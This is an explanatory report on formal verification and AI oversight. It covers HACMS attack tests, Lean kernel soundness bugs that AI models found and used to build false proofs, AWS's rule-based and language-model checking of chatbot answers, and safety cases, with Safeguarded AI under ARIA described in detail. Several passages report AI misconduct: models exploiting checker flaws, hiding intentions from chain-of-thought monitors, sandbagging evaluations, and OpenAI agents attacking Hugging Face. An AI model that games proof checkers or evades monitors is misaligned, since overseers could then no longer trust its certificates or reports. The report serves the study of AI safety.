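DARPA, the US military's research agency, had professional attackers test software of this kind in its HACMS programme. At the start, the attackers had six weeks with several vehicles and their source code, and they found serious weaknesses in every vehicle. For example, they could take over a quadcopter in flight and lock out its operator.

Researchers then replaced much of the quadcopter's software and proved, among other things, that it would ignore any message without valid credentials. The attackers again had six weeks and all the source code, but they couldn't break in.

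In the next phase, the quadcopter's mission computer ran seL4 with two partitions, one for the security-critical code and one for an ordinary Linux system with the camera software. The attackers received full administrator rights in the Linux partition. During a flight they destroyed the camera software, but they couldn't get out of their partition or disturb the flight controls. They also failed to break into a Boeing helicopter with a similar design.

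The attackers had beaten every vehicle at the start of the programme with the same time and access, so six weeks without a successful attack is an impressive improvement. It does not prove security, though, and DARPA staff helped write the published account. The programme also assumed that the hardware was correct and excluded physical attacks, and a jammer could still have kept messages from reaching the quadcopter.

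### Random tests of a verified compiler

CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that the machine code it produces behaves as the source program does. In 2011, John Regehr and colleagues tested 11 compilers with randomly generated programs and found more than 325 bugs. Fonseca and colleagues attribute 11 of these to CompCert. According to Fisher and colleagues, CompCert's bugs were in a front end that the proof did not cover and in the model of the hardware. The front end has since had its own proof.

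In the part the proof covered, Regehr's team found none of the errors they had found in every other compiler they tested, despite spending about six years of processor time looking. As in the distributed systems, the errors were in what had been assumed rather than proved.

### Accepting a proof from an author nobody trusts

Checking a formal proof is routine, even though finding one can take great ingenuity. A formal proof is a list of statements, each of which must be an axiom, a premise or the result of applying a fixed rule to earlier statements. A checker goes through the list and rejects the proof if any step breaks the rules, so it doesn't matter who wrote the proof or why.

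Factoring works in a similar way. If someone claims that 8,051 is not prime and gives the factors 83 and 97, anyone can confirm the claim by multiplying them, without trusting that person or knowing how they found the factors.

Isabelle, the proof assistant behind most of the seL4 work, is designed to keep the code that users must trust small, and a separate small program can check its proofs again. If an AI system submits a controller for the storage tank together with a proof, the trusted base leaves out the AI, its training and the search that produced the proof. It still contains:

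- the model of the tank and the specification, with all the definitions they use;
- the axioms and rules of the logic;
- the checker, and the compiler, libraries and computer that run it;
- the program that reads the checker's answer, which is what failed in IronFleet;
- the step that installs the controller, which must be the one in the proof.

The seL4 team considers an error in the proof checker very unlikely and expects far more problems from the assumptions about hardware and unproved code. That view is reasonable when honest people write the proof, but less so when an AI system writes it and may search for flaws in the checker.

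### False proofs that Lean accepted

A soundness fault lets a checker accept a proof of a false statement. In the summer of 2026, people found several such faults in Lean, the language of the CLEVER benchmark. Lean's trusted core is a small program called the kernel. Slides from Lean (2026) list several independently written kernels and note that disagreement between them can expose bugs.

On 22 July, Lean (2026) announced a fix for a bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. To exploit it, a malicious program had to run in the same process as the kernel, where it could already cheat in simpler ways. The bug did not affect users who checked suspicious proofs with comparator, the tool Lean's developers recommend.

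Three days later, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. It relied on a gap in how the kernel handled certain nested definitions. If a definition had a parameter that none of its parts used, the kernel dropped the parameter without checking it properly, so an invalid expression there could go undetected. This fault was more serious because, as Lean (2026) acknowledged, it could be exploited even with comparator.

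The false proof also passed nanoda, an independent kernel in another programming language. According to the Lean developers, quoted in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, nanoda did check the place that the official kernel missed, but an unrelated bug made it accept the expression that the proof put there. The nanoda bug was fixed a week before the official kernel's bug was reported, so only an outdated copy of nanoda accepted the proof. A third kernel, lean4lean, shared the official kernel's fault because its developers had copied that part of the design.

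In August, Lean (2026) fixed several more faults. One allowed a false proof that nanoda also accepted. Another came from the kernel's record of expressions it had already found to be equal. The kernel might fail to recognise two expressions as equal, then accept them as equal after comparing each with a third. A researcher at OpenAI found this fault using the company's internal AI models, and an OpenAI agent used it to build two false proofs. Nanoda rejected both.

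Parts outside the kernel can also fail. In September 2026, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* showed Lean accepting a nonsensical proof because of a bug in a function that extracts pieces of text. Lean isn't unusual, since Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* mentions soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants.

A second checker helps less when a proof's author searches for bugs in the checkers. If two checkers each wrongly accepted one faulty proof in 1,000, and their errors were independent, both would accept only one in a million. This calculation doesn't apply to an author who can combine a bug in one checker with a different bug in the other, as the Collatz proof did, though finding both is still harder than finding one. The Lean developers posted a repair within an hour of the report on the Collatz fault, but a repair comes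 too late for anyone who has already acted on a false certificate.

### Has the problem only moved?

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that the three-part design leaves the safety problem unsolved, having only "moved it around a bit", because someone still has to show that the world model matches reality closely enough and that the verification is sound. He would rather people spent that effort on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't be a problem. Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a popular tool for testing programs, and supports formal verification as one method among several.

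Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the position paper, replied to critics that a proof doesn't make safety easy, but a complex system without one is very likely to be unsafe, and a powerful AI is likely to find that system's weaknesses. He added that every engineering discipline works with simplified models. Chip designers, for example, follow design rules that strongly assure them a chip will work. Security also requires a model of the attacker. Proofs about software are enough if attackers can only send digital messages, but the proofs must also cover the device if attackers can reach it.

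The first HACMS tests support Omohundro's claim about systems without proofs. The Lean faults support his claim about powerful AI, but they are also awkward for him, because AI models found weaknesses in the kind of checker his approach relies on.

Hatfield-Dodds is right about where the failures occur. All 16 bugs in the distributed systems, and those in CompCert, involved assumptions behind the proofs. But moving a problem into the assumptions is useful if it is easier to solve there. Supporters of the approach can argue that the remaining assumptions are fewer, written down, and reusable in other projects.

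These cases did involve fewer assumptions. The faulty interface code in the distributed systems was typically a few hundred lines, compared with tens of thousands in each whole system, so testers could concentrate on it.

A proof doesn't automatically come with a complete list of what it assumes about the world, so whether the assumptions are written down depends on the team. The seL4 project has a public list of its assumptions. Verdi's servers depended on having enough stack memory, but that assumption appeared nowhere in the proof.

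The evidence on reuse is mixed. HACMS used the same seL4 kernel in a quadcopter and a helicopter, and Fisher and colleagues expect shared models of processors and operating systems to serve many projects. But each of the three distributed systems had its own custom shim. Sharing is also risky, because an error in a shared model affects every proof that uses it.

Threat modelling can work alongside formal verification. HACMS began with a threat model in which attackers had complete knowledge of the system but no physical access, and its proofs addressed the threats in that model.

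### Why software may be the easy case

People designed the networks, disks and processors in these proofs, and manuals describe how they should behave. UDP was already known to sometimes repeat messages, so Chapar's developers could have found the problem by reading. Fonseca and colleagues could also write a program that repeated messages on demand and run it as often as they liked. But no manual lists everything that a human body or an electricity market can do, and nobody can safely run thousands of experiments on either to find out.

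Software also has few points where outside input can enter. The seL4 team could list every entry point to the kernel, and the quadcopter could reject any message without credentials, although it had no similar way to block gusts of wind.

The HACMS vehicles flew, but the main proofs were about memory, messages and the separation of programs, and did not establish that the aircraft would stay in the air. The researchers relied on a test flight to find out how the helicopter handled with its new software, and the safety pilot noticed no difference.

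Social settings are harder still because people respond to the system, as drivers may do around automated cars, whereas a processor's instruction set stays the same whatever is proved about it.

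## Written rules and learned judgement in checking a language model's answers

Suppose an airline wants to check its chatbot's answers against its refund policy before passengers see them. The airline wrote the policy for passengers, in ordinary language full of exceptions. It could turn the policy into logical rules and have a program apply them, or it could ask a second language model whether each answer agrees with the policy.

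Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells a rule-based checker called Automated Reasoning checks. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works, and a later version of the paper, by An, Bayless and colleagues, gives detailed results. Nearly all the authors work at AWS, so the results are the developer's own.

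### A refund question, step by step

A language model first translates the policy into variables and rules. Each variable has a type and an English description, such as "whether the flight operated". Staff can review and correct the rules. When the chatbot answers a question, three language models separately translate the exchange into premises P and a conclusion C, using the policy's variables. By default, the check continues only if all three translations agree.

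In one of An and colleagues' examples, a passenger was denied boarding and did not travel, although the flight operated. The passenger asks about a refund, and the chatbot replies that one is due. The translation is:

- P: operated ∧ ¬travelled ∧ (reason = denied boarding)
- C: eligible

The translated policy contains two relevant rules:

- (operated ∧ ¬travelled) → ¬eligible
- (reason = denied boarding) → eligible

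A solver now compares P and C with the full set of rules, M. It is a program that looks for values of the variables that make a set of formulas true, or proves that there are none. It returns the first of these results that applies:

| Result | Condition |
|---|---|
| Impossible | The rules contradict P |
| Invalid | M and P together imply that C is false |
| Valid | M and P together imply C |
| Satisfiable | C is possible but doesn't follow |

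Here the result is "impossible", because one rule makes the passenger eligible and the other makes them ineligible. The two rules are consistent in general, but together they imply that nobody who is denied boarding ever misses a flight that operates. The order of the tests matters because, if the solver had started with "valid", it could have proved both that the passenger was eligible and that they weren't, as with the contradictory assumptions about the tank's inflow.

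The chatbot's answer was correct, and the error was in the translated policy. The airline's document opens with a broad statement and lists the exceptions later, and the language model had not linked the exceptions to the statement. Adding "unless the passenger was denied boarding" to the first rule fixes this. The solver then looks for a case in which the rules and premises hold but the passenger isn't eligible, finds none, and returns "valid".

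As with any such proof, the premises are taken on trust, including the passenger's claim to have been denied boarding.

### The solver is exact, but the translation isn't

A given set of formulas has only one correct result, which a separate theorem prover can confirm, but language models wrote the formulas. Suppose a passenger writes, "They wouldn't let me on because I got to the gate late." If all three models translate this as "denied boarding", the solver proves that a refund is due, and the translation gets the highest confidence score. Requiring the models to agree catches mistakes that differ between them, but not a misreading they share.

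*A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (Judson and colleagues, 2025) reports that translation also works far better when the prompt sets a fixed vocabulary and asks for logic that a solver can use. Without these instructions, even frontier models give unreliable results.

Sometimes the original text has no single correct translation into a rule. The airline's policy offers a possible refund if departure is delayed by at least five hours, but it is unclear whether passengers who travelled anyway qualify. Whoever writes the rule has to choose an interpretation, which the airline can then see and change.

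### What AWS measured

The main test used 563 answers to questions about policy documents, 377 correct and 186 faulty. Most of the faulty answers contradicted the document or left out a necessary condition. The team created most of the faulty answers by mechanically altering correct ones, so they may not resemble chatbots' real mistakes. The team checked every answer three times, using rules that no person had corrected.

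| Method | Correct answers approved (of 1,131) | Faulty answers approved (of 558) | Share of approvals that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, three translations must agree | 169 (14.9%) | 10 (1.8%) | 5.6% |
| Rules, one translation | 317 (28.0%) | 27 (4.8%) | 7.8% |
| Three language-model judges, all must approve | 366 (32.4%) | 30 (5.4%) | 7.6% |
| One judge with extended reasoning | 622 (55.0%) | 49 (8.8%) | 7.3% |

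An and colleagues' main measure is what they call soundness, the share of all decisions that are not wrong approvals. With the strictest version of the rules, 10 of 1,689 decisions were wrong approvals, so soundness was 99.4 per cent. A checker that rejected everything would score 100 per cent, so they also report the share of correct answers approved, which was 14.9 per cent. The published table doesn't separate the other 962 decisions on correct answers into those the system left undecided and those it wrongly called invalid.

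AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertised "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses", and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) repeated the figure. Accuracy in the usual sense, which counts every unapproved correct answer as an error, was 42.4 per cent in this test. The advertised number looks much more like the soundness figure, and a buyer could easily misunderstand it.

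An and colleagues defend their measure by pointing out that a company with thousands of conversations a day wants to know how often requests lead to wrong approvals. But for a passenger who has just received an approved answer, the relevant figure is the chance that the answer is wrong, which depends on how often the chatbot is right. With the error rates in the table, about 1.3 per cent of approvals would be wrong if the chatbot were right 90 per cent of the time, and 10.7 per cent if it were right half the time.

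A language model can revise an unapproved answer using the solver's feedback, which can include a specific case in which the answer would be false. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of approved answers from 9 to 46 per cent. These are the checker's own approvals, so they don't show how many of the revised answers were right. Revision never got an answer approved if its result was "impossible", which makes sense if the fault was in the rules, as in the refund example.

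Correcting the rules helps as well. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) acknowledges that results depend on how well the customer defines the policy. Several hours of human work on the airline's policy raised the number of correct answers approved from 11 to 20 out of 44, and reduced the number of faulty answers approved from 2 to 0 out of 18. But zero errors in 18 tests are compatible with a true error rate of up to 15 per cent, and only about a third of the tests had been kept out of the correction process.

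### Asking a model to judge

A language model can also apply a written policy without translating it into logic. OpenAI says it trained its o3 and o4-mini models to reason about its safety policies when they respond to risky requests. A model can judge another model's answers in the same way. AWS gave its judge models the policy document, the question, the answer and a description of each possible verdict.

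The judges were fairly consistent, with at least two of the three approving 445 answers and all three approving 396. But they often made the same mistakes, so requiring all three to approve reduced wrong approvals only from 35 to 30. For the rules, requiring three matching translations instead of one reduced wrong approvals from 27 to 10, but also lost almost half of the correct approvals. Requiring agreement probably had a larger effect on the rules because a translation contains more detail to disagree about than a one-word verdict.

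The wording of the prompt mattered much more. With AWS's prompt, a single judge based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 approved 6.3 per cent of the faulty answers. With two prompts from FACTS Grounding, a published method for checking answers against a document, the same model approved 15.2 per cent and 49.1 per cent. An error rate for a language-model judge therefore means little unless the prompt is also known.

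Judges did worse when a model could keep revising its answer until it passed. In one experiment, the model could revise each rejected answer up to ten times. The source documents did not contain answers to 14 of the questions. The rule-based checker eventually approved an answer to 1 of the 14, a group of three judges approved answers to 9, and a single judge, based on the older Claude Sonnet 3.7, approved answers to all 14. Repeated revision leads to answers that a judge wrongly approves, much as a planner's search leads to harmful plans that a network trained to recognise harm fails to flag.

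*Position* (2026), a paper in favour of symbolic checking, argues that even strong learned judges accept too many wrong answers to keep violations below 1 per cent. AWS's rules meet that limit if it applies to all answers, of which they wrongly approved 0.6 per cent, but not if it applies only to faulty answers, of which they approved 1.8 per cent. *PolicyLLM* describes another rule-based system, which did best of ten methods on a test of policy compliance, but its recall (the share of relevant cases it found) was 0.72 and its precision (the share of its findings that were right) was 0.77.

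All these measurements and arguments come from people who build or favour rule-based checkers. The judges in AWS's comparison were models from 2025, and newer models should be better at both judging and translating.

### The best case for each side

A park's admission policy shows what written rules can do. Entry in the low season costs $37.50. Seniors get 40 per cent off, or 25 per cent if they pay with credits, which cost 60 cents each and are worth a dollar. Any discount adds a $10 fee, and a 10 per cent tax applies to the "final expense". A senior with $35.40 asks a chatbot whether that is enough, and it says no.

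Two Claude models gave the same answer as the chatbot. They calculated a price of $35.75 without credits and assumed credits wouldn't help, since credits reduce the discount. The solver found that a visitor who buys 15 credits for $9 pays $35.34 in total.

The written rules also show that this result depends on applying the tax to what the visitor spends. If the tax applied to the full fee before credits, the same purchase would cost $35.94, which is too much. A park manager who disagrees with the calculation can find the rule responsible and correct it for every later question.

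Staff can test the rules separately from the translation of answers. The solver generates test cases with results it has already proved from the rules, so if staff expect a different result, the error must be in the rules. The airline can then reuse the corrected rules for thousands of questions. But one 274-page document produced 1,467 rules, which would take more than 24 hours to read at a minute each. Someone reading them one at a time could also miss conflicts like the one about denied boarding.

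Learned judgement has the advantage in situations that nobody foresaw. Suppose a passenger stayed at home because the airline's app wrongly showed the flight as cancelled. If the rules have no variable for false information from the airline, the translation may fail, or it may keep only the facts that the flight operated and the passenger didn't travel. The solver would then prove from those facts that no refund is due. A judge can read the whole message and recognise that the rule probably wasn't meant for this case.

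Some policies are vague on purpose. Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, notes that legal texts carry intent, context and deliberate vagueness that are hard to translate into logic. *Build verifiable explainability into financial services workflows with automated reasoning checks* (2025), an AWS article reposted by HKU SPACE AI Hub, says these checks aren't suitable for subjective decisions that need human judgement. For example, no complete list of conditions defines "reasonable expenses".

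A judge can explain its verdict, but the explanation may be unreliable. Both Claude models gave plausible reasons for their wrong answer about the park. A judge may also guess at missing information when it should send the question to a person, as happened with the unanswerable questions.

### Combining rules and judgement

A checker can use logic for the parts of a task that have exact rules and a learned model for the rest. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (2026) describes such a system for writing reports in a regulated field. Symbolic checks test whether the input data meet fixed constraints, and a mix of symbolic and learned methods looks for unsupported claims in the text. Only the symbolic checks provide formal guarantees.

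Giving a judge written rules doesn't always improve its decisions. When AWS gave its three judges the extracted rules instead of the policy document, wrong approvals fell from 26 to 18, but correct approvals also fell, from 304 to 259. Given both, the judges wrongly approved 37 answers, more than with the document alone.

Another option is to check what an AI system does instead of what it writes. *LEANGUARD* (2026) checks each tool call, such as a command to pay a refund, against a reviewed policy, trusted data and the record of earlier actions. Such a command already has fields for the booking and the amount, so the checker doesn't have to interpret English prose. The checker's guarantee still depends on the policy and data, so a wrong booking record could let through a refund that should have been blocked.

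### Safety cases

Engineers also need to make decisions that no solver can settle, such as whether to continue training a powerful model, and they can write a safety case for these. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The argument divides a broad safety claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each, which can include proofs, tests and expert judgement. The assumptions are explicit, as in guaranteed-safe AI, but people decide whether the evidence is good enough.

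OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, applies safety cases to the reinforcement learning stage of training. OpenAI believes developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run for a frontier model. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

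The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarises initial guidelines that need very different kinds of evidence to check. Under these guidelines, developers should store records of what agents do in a form that nobody can alter, which an inspector can check directly. They should also attack their own sandboxes, the isolated environments in which models train, to find ways out. Finally, they should measure how often models recognise that they are being tested, and stop if this passes a threshold. Choosing the threshold takes judgement, and so does deciding how many failed attacks on a sandbox are enough.

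Another guideline is that automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning when they score its work. Otherwise, the model could learn to hide its intentions from monitors that read the reasoning. OpenAI found that graders had accidentally seen the reasoning in some training runs. Redwood Research examined OpenAI's analysis of the effects in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* and mostly agreed with it. Records can show whether a grader had access to the reasoning, but finding out whether that access made the model harder to monitor takes experiments and interpretation.

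Interpreting test results also requires assumptions. Anthropic has sketched safety cases for a hypothetical model that might deliberately do badly on tests of its abilities. A low score from such a model is reassuring only if its developers can also argue that it didn't underperform on purpose.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model moves to the next stage of development or deployment. OpenAI also trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out of its sandboxes. It no longer relies on sandboxes alone, because its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. Its safety case therefore also needs evidence for monitoring and alignment, and someone has to judge whether the safeguards are likely to fail together.

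### What an auditor could find

An auditor can look for different errors in each design:

| Design | Errors an auditor can find | Errors an auditor may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Rules and a solver | Missing exceptions, conflicting rules, wrong translations in saved records | Situations the rules have no variable for, and mistranslations outside the sample |
| Learned judge | High error rates on test answers, verdicts that change with the prompt | The cause of a particular wrong verdict, and errors unlike those in the tests |
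| Rules combined with a judge | Faulty rules, and questions sent to the judge that a rule could settle | A misreading that affects both the translation and the judge |
| Safety case | Claims without evidence, safeguards that were switched off, outdated tests | Risks that no claim mentions, and tests that the model recognised |

When a refund is disputed, an auditor can use the records of a rule-based check to find out whether the error was in the policy, the rules based on it or the translation of the passenger's message. If a learned judge did the check instead, the auditor can change one detail at a time and see when the verdict changes, but this may not show whether the next passenger will be treated the same way.

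Auditors also need the test data. AWS hasn't published its extended set of questions and answers, so outsiders can't repeat its main comparison exactly. An airline can still run its own trial. Its staff would label a few hundred real chatbot answers, including some given to passengers whose situations the policy doesn't mention, and then run both kinds of checker on the same answers.

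## The Safeguarded AI programme's attempt to build the whole arrangement

Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the British research funding agency ARIA, set out to build a world model, a safety specification and a verifier as one toolkit and to use them on a real system. It began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. Its plans have changed a good deal.

### The gatekeeper

In the original thesis (2024), David Dalrymple, the programme's first director, called for a bound on the probability of harm that holds for every plausible starting condition, which testing can't provide. He proposed to get it from a gatekeeper, an AI-based safeguard that lets an AI agent operate only within limits people have agreed for the task.

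The gatekeeper uses frontier AI models for three jobs. They help experts write the world model and the specification, they search for proofs and write them up as certificates, and one of them becomes the policy after training that makes it easier to verify. A proof checker, rather than any of these models, decides whether the policy passes, and the checker should have a formal proof that it works correctly.

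Dalrymple soon relaxed the standard a little, revising the thesis to also accept estimates that are certain to be right only with unlimited computation, provided the system searches for worst cases. That is level 7 on the position paper's scale for verifiers, one level below what the paper counts as a strong guarantee.

Dalrymple also hoped the gatekeeper would persuade rival AI developers to use powerful AI only behind such safeguards. In his simplified game-theoretic model, they would have reason to agree if this approach could protect the world from rogue AI within 15 years and deliver more than 5 per cent of unconstrained AI's economic value in the meantime.

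### One policy from start to finish

Suppose a grid operator wants an AI system to control a large battery without overloading a nearby power line. Under the 2024 design, the work might go as follows:

| Step | What happens | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Engineers and AI assistants model the demand, the line and the battery | A team of human experts audits the model |
| 2 | They write the specification: at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of an overload per day | Representatives of the people affected agree on the limit |
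| 3 | An AI system proposes a policy with a certificate | Nobody |
| 4 | The checker accepts or refuses the certificate | Nobody |
| 5 | The policy is ready for service | The representatives decide whether to deploy it |
| 6 | A monitor compares the grid with the model, and a backup policy takes over if verification fails | Nobody at that moment |

If the AI system can prove only a limit of 3 in 10,000 for its first policy, the checker rejects the policy. The software may also return a counterexample, such as a hot evening when a second line is out of service, and the training process can add that evening to its examples. The next policy comes with a valid proof of a limit of 0.8 in 10,000, so the checker accepts it.

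The three human approvals concern things that a proof can't settle. The representatives in step 2, for instance, should know that a limit of 1 in 10,000 per day allows a risk of up to 3.6 per cent per year. The audit in step 1 matters most, because the checker takes the model as given and won't catch any errors in it that the auditors miss.

### The change of course

ARIA planned to give £18 million to a single non-profit organisation for the machine-learning work, but stopped the selection shortly before applications closed. In the interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, 2025), Dalrymple explains that frontier models had exceeded his expectations for a year. He now expected that many of the capabilities the money was meant to fund would arrive anyway, and thought that ARIA would probably have selected none of the applicants.

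Ammann, who now directs the programme, set out the new plan in May 2026. The £18 million, almost a third of the budget, goes into tools for writing models, specifications and proofs. She also thinks timely international agreement on a gatekeeper workflow is less likely than before, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. AI systems are getting better at attacking software, and HACMS has already shown that verified software can withstand expert attackers.

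Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control now use the internet for connections that once ran over dedicated wires, and a firewall could protect these systems.

A firewall works whether or not the attacker's AI is behind a gatekeeper, so this plan doesn't depend on rivals agreeing to anything. But it achieves less than the original design, because a proof about a firewall limits only what an attacker can do to one network, not what a powerful AI might do elsewhere. The plan also puts off the hardest part of that design, which is formally specifying safety in the real world. Dalrymple had wanted to answer critics who think nobody can do this, but a firewall mostly needs a model of messages and computers.

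ARIA plans to release the toolkit as open source, partly so that AI companies can train models with it. Dalrymple argues that it will be much harder for a model to cheat a proof checker than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case. This is probably true, but such training would also reward a model for finding faults in the checker like those in Lean.

### Why trust moves to the specifications

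As AI systems do more of the proving, Ammann writes, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". Suppose AI agents produce 1,000 verified components, each with a 200-page proof and two pages of specifications and assumptions. A checker can verify the 200,000 pages of proof, but people still have to read the 2,000 pages of specifications and assumptions. A mistake in those pages is now the most likely reason for a component to fail.

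The programme therefore funds tools that show reviewers edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. If an AI system chooses what to show, reviewers depend on it to pick the assumption that matters. Ammann considers how much AI systems that may not be aligned or reliable can help people an open question. Fixed tests, such as IBM's check for vacuous passes, would give reviewers some evidence that doesn't depend on an AI system's choices.

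Ammann describes a setup for automated control of physical systems in which engineers certify a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller as one system. The proof must therefore cover the switch to the backup as well as the separate parts.

The certificate also has to cover performance, so the system can't pass by always using the backup. In other applications, the AI system only recommends a plan and a person decides whether to follow it, which adds another point of human approval.

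### Building a large model from small ones

A model of a national grid would be too large to check in one piece. Assume-guarantee reasoning, which the computer scientist Amir Pnueli formulated in 1985, lets engineers check it one component at a time. Each component has an assumption about what its neighbours send it and a guarantee about what it sends them. Engineers prove that the component stays safe and meets its guarantee as long as its assumption holds.

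Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, write this as two conditions. Let s be the component's state, i its input, u(s, i) its next state and v(s) its output. If φ means that the state is safe, α is the assumption and γ is the guarantee, then:

- φ(s) and α(i) imply φ(u(s, i));
- φ(s) implies γ(v(s)).

Suppose tank A pumps water into tank B. Each tank holds 10,000 litres, and its pump runs for a minute whenever the level at the start of that minute is at least 9,000 litres. A's pump moves 100 litres a minute and B's moves 120.

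B's assumption is that it receives at most 100 litres a minute, and its safe states are those with at most 9,100 litres. If the level is below 9,000, the pump is off and the level stays below 9,100 for the next minute. If the level is 9,000 or more, the pump is on and the level falls by at least 20 litres. So B stays safe while its assumption holds.

A's assumption is that it receives at most 80 litres a minute from outside. By the same reasoning, its level never exceeds 9,080 litres. A's guarantee is that it sends B at most 100 litres a minute, because its pump can't move more.

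A's guarantee matches B's assumption, so both tanks are safe if they start in safe states and the outside supply stays within 80 litres a minute. Nobody had to analyse the tanks together, which saves a lot of work in larger systems. If each tank's model has 1,000 states, a joint model of ten tanks has 10³⁰ states, while ten separate models have 10,000 in total.

Now suppose the engineers give A a pump that moves 130 litres a minute. A's guarantee no longer meets B's assumption, so the combined proof fails. The tanks may still be safe, because A receives only 80 litres a minute and can't send 130 for long. To prove that they are, the engineers would need a different guarantee for A, such as a limit on the total flow over ten minutes.

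The method also covers only the connections that the engineers put in the model. If the model leaves out a fuse that both pumps share, one fault can stop both, even though neither tank has sent the other too much water.

### When the promises are circular

Suppose two pumping stations form a ring, and each sends on exactly as much water as it receives. Each comes with a guarantee that it will send at most 100 litres a minute, provided it receives at most 100. If 500 litres a minute are going round the ring, both guarantees still hold, because neither station is receiving 100 or less. The two guarantees alone therefore don't limit the flow.

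The engineers can rule this out if both flows start at or below 100 and each station's output depends only on what it received in earlier minutes. Both flows are then within the limit in the first minute, which keeps them within it in the second, and so on. Both conditions are necessary. Flows that start at 500 stay there, and if the stations responded instantly, both flows could jump to 500 at the same moment without violating either station's equation.

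The delay is already part of Capucci and Myers' conditions, because a component's output v(s) depends on its present state but not on its present input. To combine components, engineers check that the components' guarantees, together with the assumption about the outside world, imply every component's assumption. They must also check that the components' guarantees imply the whole system's guarantee. The system must still start in a safe state.

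Finding suitable promises is harder than checking them. *Compositional Synthesis via a Convex Parameterization of Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (Ghasemi, Sadraddini and Belta, 2020) notes that this is especially true when the promises are circular. Physical systems that change continuously also have no "next minute" on which to base the argument. *A contract negotiation scheme for safety verification of interconnected systems* (2023) describes circular reasoning in such systems as non-trivial in general.

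### Combining stability certificates

A grid should also return to normal after a disturbance. Engineers can prove this with a Lyapunov function V, which is zero in the normal state and positive in every other state. Capucci and Myers use certificates of the form

dV/dt ≤ α(a) − κ(V),

where α(a) measures the size of the disturbance a, and κ is a function that starts at zero and increases without limit. If there is no disturbance, V falls towards zero. If the disturbance is limited, V falls whenever κ(V) is greater than α(a), so the system ends up near its normal state. This is an assume-guarantee argument with sizes in place of yes-or-no conditions.

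Suppose one part of the grid disturbs another, and their certificates are

dV₁/dt ≤ a − V₁ and dV₂/dt ≤ cV₁ − V₂.

Adding them gives

d(V₁ + V₂)/dt ≤ a − (1 − c)V₁ − V₂.

If c is 0.5, V₁ + V₂ is a valid certificate for both parts together. If c is 1.5, the V₁ term becomes positive and the sum proves nothing. Capucci and Myers keep track of how much of this margin each connection uses, which they call slack, and require that enough remains at the end. (In their example of two systems in series, the printed condition on the slack uses the first system's assumption, α₁, where it should use the second's, α₂.)

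The grid can be stable even if the check fails. With c = 1.5, the engineers can instead use 3V₁ + V₂, which gives a valid certificate because it changes at a rate of at most 3a − 1.5V₁ − V₂.

This kind of reweighting doesn't always work if the two parts disturb each other. Suppose the first part disturbs the second by up to c₁V₁ and the second disturbs the first by up to c₂V₂. A weighted sum then works only if c₁ × c₂ is less than 1, which control engineers call a small-gain condition. If c₁ is 1.5 and c₂ is 0.5, the product is 0.75 and the condition holds. If c₂ is 0.8 instead, the product is 1.2, and a small disturbance could keep growing as it goes back and forth.

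Capucci and Myers also prove that a certificate for a simpler model carries over to a detailed one if the simpler model correctly tracks the detailed model's steps. Their paper is purely theoretical and leaves practical tools to future work.

### What the programme had produced by November 2026

Both authors had ARIA grants, so their paper is a result of the programme. ARIA lists 22 funded projects on theory, which together are meant to produce a dissertation-length definition of languages for models, specifications, controllers and certificates.

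The most practical results come from a team working on medicine supply chains. According to ARIA, the team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply chain processes and identified promising applications. This groundwork is useful, but it does not yet provide a guarantee about a working supply chain.

The cybersecurity work had barely begun. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* announced £20 million for teams to build verified software in eight-week sprints, with an independent team attacking the results in every cycle. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, a notice of the first funding call, offered £2.5 million to £3.5 million to each team of builders and £2 million to £3 million to the attackers. The call closed on 1 July, but ARIA's programme page still didn't list the winners in mid-November. Applicants to a second call were due to hear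 by 30 November.

| Area | Reported by mid-November 2026 | Still an aim |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Capucci and Myers' rules for combining certificates | A shared language for models, specifications and certificates |
| Supply chains | Interviews, models and a choice of applications | A working AI system with a safety guarantee |
| Governance | ARIA had funded six teams | Fair procedures for agreeing on acceptable risks |
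| Cybersecurity | Two funding calls | Verified software that withstands the attackers |

ARIA's programme page lists no system that has gone through all the steps in the battery example, from an audited model to a certified policy in service. Teams may have made progress that isn't listed there. The first attacks on verified components should provide much better evidence, especially if ARIA publishes the specifications and threat models along with the results. Engineers could then tell whether a successful attack worked because the checker accepted a bad proof or because the proof left out something the attackers could do.
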